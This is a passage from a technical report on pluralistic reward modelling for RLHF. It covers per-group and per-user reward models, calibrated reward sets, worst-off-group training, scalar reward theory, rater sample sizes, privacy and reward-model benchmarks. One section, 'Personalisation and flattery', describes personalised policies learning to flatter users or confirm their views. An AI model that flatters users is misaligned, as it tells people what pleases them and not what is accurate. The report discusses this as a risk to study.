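A spread also doesn't show who holds which opinion. Suppose two groups, X and Y, are the same size. X values responses 1 and 3 at 1 and response 2 at 0, and Y has the opposite values. All three responses have the same spread, but a conversation that uses responses 1 and 2 gives each group a total of 1, while one that uses responses 1 and 3 gives X 2 and Y 0.

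Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, use a similar example to argue for keeping a complete reward function for each group. They consider a spread sufficient when the system gives only one response, as in most language model training. But a chatbot answers the same people many times, and a spread can't show whether the same group loses every time.

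The most direct solution is to give each rater a separate output in the reward model. This requires rater identifiers and many answers per person, and it cannot make predictions for new users.

Mixture models need less data from each person because they assume that raters belong to a few groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns one reward function per group with expectation-maximisation, the general method behind the Dawid–Skene procedure. Expectation-maximisation usually alternates between estimating the probability that each rater belongs to each group and retraining the reward functions, with each rater's answers weighted by those probabilities.

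Suppose a rater has given three answers. The reward function for group X assigns those answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. The one for group Y assigns them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.06. If the groups are equally large, the rater has an 85% chance of belonging to X. Based on the first answer alone, the chance would be 73%. When each rater gives only one answer, the estimates of group membership rest on very little evidence. The developer also still has to choose the number of groups.

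### Inferring preferences from past choices

A fixed set of groups also can't represent someone who shares some opinions with each of them. Variational preference learning instead describes each user with a list of numbers, z, that it infers from a few of their past comparisons. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads the comparisons and outputs a distribution over z. The reward model then scores each response using a value of z drawn from that distribution. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

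$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y^+,z)-r(y^-,z)\big) + D\big(q(z\mid\text{past choices}),\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with z added. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a default distribution p, so q stays close to p unless there is evidence that a user is unusual.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users. In one test, users ranked four kinds of pet. In the others, each user chose between answers from the UltraFeedback dataset using a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often each reward model, built on GPT-2, predicted a user's choice.

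| Test | Standard | Distributional | Inferred z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs on which users disagree | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The standard model's results on UltraFeedback look worse than they would be in practice, because the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. If two equally common types of user always disagree, any single score is right half the time. If real users disagreed on only a fifth of pairs, and the method gained 25 points on those and nothing on the rest, the overall gain would be 5 points. The experiment shows that a few of a user's choices can distinguish users with simple and consistent preferences, but real users may apply different criteria to different questions.

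*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops the idea by varying the influence of z, which affects the score more when a user's past choices give a clear signal and less when they don't.

### Matching the population's split

Pairwise calibration works without rater identifiers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the budget example, functions with a total weight of 0.6 should score A higher, and the rest should score B higher. The calibration error is the squared difference between the total weight and the share of raters, averaged over all pairs.

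A small set of reward functions can be enough. If we could copy the reward functions of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would keep it to 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of roughly this size always exists, but that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, so they build the set one function at a time.

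The first reward model is trained to match the share of raters who prefer each response, but in the set of reward models it counts as one full vote for whichever response it scores higher. The algorithm subtracts this vote from the raters' share and trains the second model on the difference, called the residual. Since the two responses in a pair come in random order, the second model's loss is lowest when its predicted probability equals the residual plus one half.

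| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | First model's vote | Residual | Second model's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget answers | 60% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Another divided pair | 25% | 0 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| A pair on which everyone agrees | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

On both divided pairs, the second model learns to score the minority's preferred response higher. On the last pair, its training favours neither response. After training this model, the algorithm chooses new weights for all the models to minimise the calibration error, computes new residuals and trains a third model. It stops after a fixed number of models or when the error on held-out data stops falling.

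If the second model ranks the last pair the same way as everyone else, its best weight is 0.325, and the average error falls from 0.074 to 0.004. If it ranks the pair the opposite way, its best weight is 0.217, and the error falls only to 0.027. Adding a minority view can therefore make the set less accurate on questions that nobody disputes.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error any single ranking could achieve, and the gains tapered off after about six. A single ranking is a weak baseline, however, because it must put all its weight on one side of each pair. This gives it an error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% exactly. The set's advantage is that each of its reward functions can train a different policy.

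### Groups that the data cannot identify

A perfectly calibrated set may still represent opinions that nobody holds. In the earlier example, two populations with entirely different rankings split 50–50 on every pair, so a set that copies one population's rankings would also be perfectly calibrated for the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same shares, and aim only to match the shares, not to recover real groups.

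This matters most when a developer names the reward functions, for example "the courtesy group", or uses them to decide who is treated unfairly. Collecting several answers from each rater can rule out many of the false explanations. Without several answers per rater, the reward functions are better understood as a summary of the votes than as a description of people.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. Their Reddit dataset has the most agreement of the four, with an average of 84% of raters on the majority side. Even there, with a calibration error of 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that functions which disagree with people more than about 88% of the time have at most half the total weight. A function could therefore be quite extreme without counting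 as an outlier.

### Training for the worst-off group

A developer with several reward functions can train one policy for everyone, choose from a set of policies, or adapt the policy to each user. Chakraborty and colleagues train one policy for the group that it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_g F_g(\pi)$$

F is group g's expected score under policy π, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Suppose group X values A at 1 and B at 0, and group Y has the opposite values. If 90% of users belong to X and we ignore the penalty, maximising the average means always giving A. The worst-off rule gives each response half the time, so each group has an expected score of 0.5. The split would be the same if Y were 1% of users, because group size doesn't enter the formula.

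The rule needs scores on a common scale, as does taking the minimum of two quality scores, and comparisons alone don't provide one. If both of Y's scores happen to be 1 higher, Y's scores are never below X's, so the rule always gives A, the response Y likes less. Poddar and colleagues had a related problem when training policies for different users, because the users' learned scores had very different scales. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to another, which is always between 0 and 1. This makes the scores usable but removes any information about how much each person has at stake.

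Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of the best policy for a particular group. The guaranteed shortfall is larger when the group is smaller and its preferences are more distinctive. This impossibility result, as they call it, compares a shared policy with one made for that group alone, so when groups want different things, any shared policy will fall short for at least one of them, even a policy trained for the worst-off group.

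The paper's demonstration used film reviews. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive text and didn't mind its length, while a minority wanted short text and didn't mind its tone. Training on a single reward produced positive text but didn't satisfy the minority's preference for brevity. The paper reports that the worst-off rule did better, both here and with a 7-billion-parameter model. But this conflict is easy to resolve because short, positive text would satisfy both groups, unlike a conflict in which the groups want opposite things and one can gain only if the other loses.

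### Pareto-optimal sets

A developer can keep a set of policies that represent different compromises instead of choosing one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for someone without being worse for someone else. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues look for such policies with lexicase selection, which treats each recorded comparison as a separate test.

The method starts with many random candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps only the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then only those that also agree with the second, and so on. If no remaining candidate agrees with a comparison, the method skips it. When one candidate is left, it goes into the next generation. The method repeats this with new random orders until the generation is full. It then makes small random changes to the new generation's candidates and repeats the process with them.

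In the budget example, 60% of the random orders put a vote for A before any vote for B. Unless earlier comparisons have already decided the selection, about 60% of the selected candidates will therefore favour A. The minority keeps its share without anyone labelling its members. But a mistaken answer early in the order has as much influence as a considered one.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if raters make no errors, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best one for any group, because it can combine different groups' preferences in a way that suits none of them. They also report better results than earlier methods in grid games, simulated robot tasks and language model training on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data.

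A set of policies still needs a rule for answering each user. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, merging them into one, letting the user choose a policy, or picking a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety but satisfies fewer people. If 60% of users prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the policy gives A 60% of the time and B otherwise, users get their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always gave A.

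### Personalisation and flattery

Personalisation could in principle give every user the answer they prefer. Poddar and colleagues personalise the policy by giving it the user's z as an extra input. A new user first compares a few pairs of responses, and the system can choose the pairs that would reveal most about z. In a simulated control task, choosing pairs this way achieved the same performance with half as many comparisons.

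Personalisation is risky because some people prefer answers that agree with them. If a user consistently chooses responses that praise their work or confirm their political views, the encoder will record that preference and the policy will learn to satisfy it. OpenAI believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers even when pooled across ChatGPT's users. Personalisation removes a check on this tendency, because users who dislike flattery no longer affect the answers that others receive.

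In the UltraFeedback test, one simulated user always chose the more helpful answer, even when the other was more honest. In those cases, the benchmark gave the reward model a point for predicting that the user would prefer the less honest answer. A developer may not want to train a policy to act on such predictions, even though they are correct.

Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward functions small partly because, they warn, extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. A small set limits how closely the system can follow one person's wishes, but one of its functions could still reward flattery if enough raters prefer it. A more direct safeguard is to personalise tone, length and level of detail while using the same accuracy score for everyone. If a user who values courtesy asked for help with a budget, the system would then still tell them, politely, that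 they had counted the rent twice.

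## When one number is enough: information, cost and measurement

Reward models that represent groups, qualities or distributions separately need more answers per item and require the developer to make more decisions. Whether they are worth the extra effort depends partly on an older dispute in reinforcement learning about whether a single number can represent a goal.

### The dispute over scalar reward

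In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned good openings and how to balance influence against territory without a separate reward for either. They add that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives and can come from people, for example through thumbs-up ratings.

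Silver and colleagues take the reward as given and ask which abilities it produces. That assumption suits Go, where the winner is undisputed, better than chatbot answers, which people disagree about. The reward hypothesis, which they mention only to distinguish it from their own hypothesis, is more relevant to human feedback. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the total of some scalar reward.

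In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that weighted sums can't reach some compromises, as in the earlier example of three policies for accuracy and courtesy. They also say that no scalar can represent lexicographic goals, such as "put accuracy first, and use courtesy only to break ties". They are right about continuous scores but not about ratings on a short scale. With two five-point scales, 5 × accuracy + courtesy always gives the right order, because one step of accuracy adds 5 and courtesy can differ by at most 4. The formula fails for averages over many answers, where a policy whose accuracy is 0.1 higher and whose courtesy is 1 lower should win but loses by half a point.

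Two of their other arguments hold even if a scalar can express the goal. A system that learns from separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, and people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. For a developer, these are the stronger arguments, since priorities often change after a product's release. A developer who has separate ratings of accuracy and courtesy can then combine them with a new formula instead of collecting new overall scores.

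### Conditions for a single number

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when a scalar reward is enough. It starts from preferences between outcomes, including gambles such as a coin toss between two responses. Four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory. The last column adds examples from human feedback.

| Condition | What it requires | What would violate it |
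|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | A rater says two responses can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majority votes form a cycle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better | A limit on average rudeness |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain in courtesy makes up for any loss of accuracy |

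If all four hold, and only then, each outcome has a utility, a number whose average ranks every gamble correctly.

The violation of independence is the least obvious. In the earlier example, policy P scored 1 for accuracy and 0 for courtesy, Q scored the reverse, and R scored 0.45 on both. Suppose the developer wants the highest accuracy with an average courtesy of at least 0.4. The developer prefers R to P, because P falls below the limit. Now suppose P and R are each mixed equally with Q. The mix of P and Q averages 0.5 on both qualities, and the mix of R and Q averages 0.225 for accuracy and 0.725 for courtesy. Both mixes meet the limit, and the one with P is more accurate, so the preference reverses. The goal may still be sensible, but no fixed score for each answer can express it.

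For behaviour that takes several steps, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Adding the same step before two continuations may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that depends on that step, but may not change it in any other way. A user who wants exactly one summary, in either the first message or the second, violates this condition because the value of a summary in the second message depends on whether the first had one. A reward model can't represent that preference if its input is only the latest message, but it can if its input is the whole conversation.

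*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) focuses on what these conditions exclude. A scalar reward cannot represent a goal whose parts are incomparable, and the paper recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

The theorem also applies to a single set of preferences, but reward modelling combines preferences from many raters. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each rater's preferences are transitive, but their majority votes form a cycle. Giving each rater a utility doesn't solve this by itself, because the theorem doesn't supply a common scale for adding different raters' utilities.

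Ordinary comparisons also don't reveal a utility. Utility theory measures it with gambles. If a rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, then B's utility is 80% of the way from C's to A's. Such questions could measure one person's strength of preference on a proper scale, though many people would probably find them strange. Bowling and colleagues also acknowledge that human choices often break the rules of utility theory.

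### When to reduce the data

Policy training needs one number for each response, which sets how much more or less likely the algorithm makes that response. Nash learning doesn't use reward scores, but it still uses the probability that one response beats another. The developer can choose when to compute the number.

Hahami and colleagues propose keeping a distribution of possible rewards until policy training, then reducing it to one effective score. In their formula, the right score depends on how strongly training pushes the policy towards high rewards, so a developer can't calculate it from an average stored when the labels were collected.

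Keeping a full record of the feedback can't reduce what a good method could achieve, but using it can make a particular model worse, because each separate output for a group or rater learns from fewer answers. If raters differ only through independent mistakes about a fact, one probability that the answer is right is enough for training. A single score is also enough when the developer serves one audience, has settled how much each quality counts, and won't change those weights later.

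### The number of raters for one item

Suppose a developer wants to know what share p of a group prefers A to B, within a margin m and with 95% confidence. For a random sample of independent raters, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

An even split takes the most raters to measure. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.05, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384 raters. At the same margin, a 60–40 split takes 369 and a 90–10 split 138. Widening the margin from five points to ten reduces the number for an even split to 96.

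These are figures for one group and one pair of responses. Five groups and 10,000 pairs would take about 19 million answers. To measure the difference between two groups within five points, the developer needs about 768 raters in each, because both estimates contribute error. A larger sample doesn't help if the raters aren't typical of their group.

### Sharing information across items

Reward models need far fewer ratings per item because they learn from similar items. In the simplest case, 96 pairs each contain a blunt answer and a polite one, and four people from the group judge each pair. Those 384 judgments are enough to estimate the share of the group that prefers the polite answer to within five percentage points, provided that share is the same on every pair. But if 80% of the group prefers the polite answer on half the pairs and 40% does on the other half, the pooled estimate will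 approach 60%. That is 20 points off on every pair, and adding raters won't correct the error.

A better method combines raters' answers on a pair with a prediction from other pairs. One answer on a 60–40 pair has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so a prediction with a typical error of ten points is as informative as 0.24 / 0.10² = 24 raters. With five raters on the pair, adding this prediction lowers the typical error from 22 points to 9. Reaching the five-point margin would still take 345 raters, compared with 369 without the prediction. A prediction with a typical error of three points would reduce the number to about 102.

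Sharing information between similar items helps most when a rough estimate is enough. It works only if the model can identify which items are alike and the developer knows how large the model's errors are. The developer can measure those errors by having more raters judge a sample of pairs. The risk is greatest for small groups, because a model trained mainly on other people's answers may predict a small group's opinions badly, and there are few answers from the group to correct it.

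Models can share information across people too. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that learns a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each rater. With five functions, a new rater's answers need to determine only five weights that add up to one. But the weights can't be negative, so if all five functions score A above B, the model can't represent anyone who prefers B. The network that Kagrecha and colleagues trained to combine raters' answers also shares information across questions, with an estimated saving of 20% on a large project.

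### The privacy cost of rater-level records

Linking a person's answers to one another makes that person easier to identify. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict disagreement between raters. Its four datasets are public and include rater identifiers, individual labels, and raters' age and gender. In two of them, the same four people labelled 500 items each and explained their answers in writing. The files for these two also give the raters' nationality and education. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could probably tell which of the four it was, and then read hundreds of that person's judgements.

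Larger groups protect raters less than their size suggests. Another of the datasets has 506 raters. Two genders, five age bands and ten nationalities make 100 combinations, with an average of about five raters each, and some raters will be the only one with their combination. These datasets cover sarcasm, irony and sentence meaning. Preference data can be more sensitive, because a person's choices between answers about religion or politics reveal their views, and a chatbot user's record may include private prompts.

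Developers can publish broader age bands, restrict access to rater profiles, or give each rater a new identifier for every batch of comparisons. With new identifiers, researchers can still link a rater's comparisons within a batch, but they can't see habits that show up only over a longer period.

Developers may also be able to collect less information about raters. The system that won the competition improved greatly when given examples of a rater's past labels, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. A developer who only wants to predict raters' answers could start with past labels alone, but would still need demographic details from some raters to check whether the finished system serves one group worse than another.

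### What accuracy hides

Most evaluations count how often the reward model picks the response that won the vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. The table compares four predictions of the chance that a rater picks A. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each rater's answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the answer, counting A as 1 and B as 0. Lower is better for both.

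| Prediction | Verdict against the majority | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | Tie | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | Correct | 1.85 | 0.39 |

Predictions of 0.60 and 0.99 get the same accuracy score, although only 0.60 matches how the raters split. Accuracy counts 0.99 as correct and 0.40 as wrong, but 0.99 scores much worse than 0.40 on both other measures. Learning how divided people are therefore doesn't improve a richer model's accuracy.

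Hahami and colleagues make a similar complaint about training, where one rater's 51% confidence and another's 99% become the same label. The problem comes from the labels, and soft labels avoid it, but they attribute it to the Bradley–Terry loss and recommend the Brier score.

Measuring the benefit of good probabilities takes a lot of data. On a 60–40 pair, predicting the exact split improves log loss by only 0.02 over predicting 50–50, and it takes about 370 answers to distinguish the two predictions with 95% confidence. The answers can come from many different pairs, but a benchmark that lists only one winner per pair doesn't include individual answers.

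### What reward-model benchmarks score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the benchmark used for many results in earlier sections. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties section, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness because preferences are subjective, and they took a cautious approach to safety questions on which users might disagree. These choices make the scores easier to interpret, but they remove the cases where a single score and a richer model should differ most.

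The ties section comes closest to testing for such cases. Each of its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. A model passes if it scores "red" 3, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1. It fails if it scores "red" 5 and "green" 1.5 with "brown" still at 1, because "red" and "green" are further apart than "green" and "brown". The test therefore penalises strong, arbitrary preferences between right answers, but it involves no disagreement between people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the section because the paper's evaluation needs exactly one best response.

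Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They then trained policies with 17 reward models. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Among reward models without these mismatches, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of policy training.

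A gain of one or two benchmark points is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will produce a better policy. Most of the tests used on the policies themselves measure skills such as maths, coding and factual recall, so a policy could do well on all of them and still give answers that one group of people dislikes.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well a reward model fits individual users. The two responses in each pair are of equal general quality, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The paper reports that the best current reward models struggle with this task, and that benchmark scores correlate strongly with the quality of the resulting answers, both when the reward model is used to choose among responses and when it is used to train a policy. Serving a known user is a different task from estimating how a population divides.

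### Measures from research on disagreement

The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe has two tasks that preserve disagreement among raters. In one, systems predict the share of raters who chose each label. In the other, they predict each rater's own label.

The organisers replaced log loss with distances between the predicted and actual shares, citing earlier work that found log loss behaved counterintuitively. One oddity of log loss is that a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on a 60–40 item and 0 on a unanimous one. For unordered labels, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the errors in all the shares. A perfect prediction then always scores 0, and a prediction of 99–1 for a 60–40 split scores 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78.

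For ordered labels they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far off a prediction is along the scale. If every rater answers 5, a prediction that they all answer 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a prediction that they all answer 1 has a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

The Manhattan distance is a poor choice when each pair has only one rater. If raters would split 60–40 on a pair, a single label records the split as either 100–0 or 0–100. Predicting 60–40 then gives an average distance of 0.96, while predicting 100–0 gives 0.80, so the overconfident prediction scores better. Log loss doesn't have this problem, so it is the better choice for most preference datasets.

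The results show that the tasks are hard. On the irony dataset, which averages five raters per item, the best system's distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution. These distances mean errors of about 21 and 26 percentage points in the share of raters who saw irony. Much of this error may be chance, because on an item with a true 60–40 split, five raters' answers differ from that split by 17 points on average. When predicting individual raters' labels on the same dataset, the best system was wrong 29% of the time and the simple baseline 32%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

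The top three systems predicted individual labels first and calculated the shares from them, which suggests that rater-level data can help even when the developer only wants to know how a group divides. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new raters.

### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would train a single-score reward model and a richer one of the same size on the same answers, use each to train a policy, and have people from different groups judge the results. Most existing studies compare only the reward models, use simulated raters, or change several things at once.

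On RewardBench 2, a model based on Gemma 2 27B that predicts a distribution of scores got 76.7%, and a single-score model with the same base got 75.8%. The benchmark doesn't control for differences in their training, and accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the predicted distribution. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes an earlier result in which models that predict a mean and variance did about as well as Bradley–Terry models. Ali and colleagues (2026), cited in *Hidden Consensus*, found that the mix of raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can all change how a trained model behaves. Their finding concerns the data and the training procedure rather than the form of the reward model.

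The human evaluation in such an experiment needn't be very expensive. If people from each group compare the two policies' answers side by side, about 384 independent judgements per group will measure the win rate to within five percentage points. Each judgement can use a different prompt, because the experiment needs only the group's average preference between the policies, not how the group splits on each prompt.
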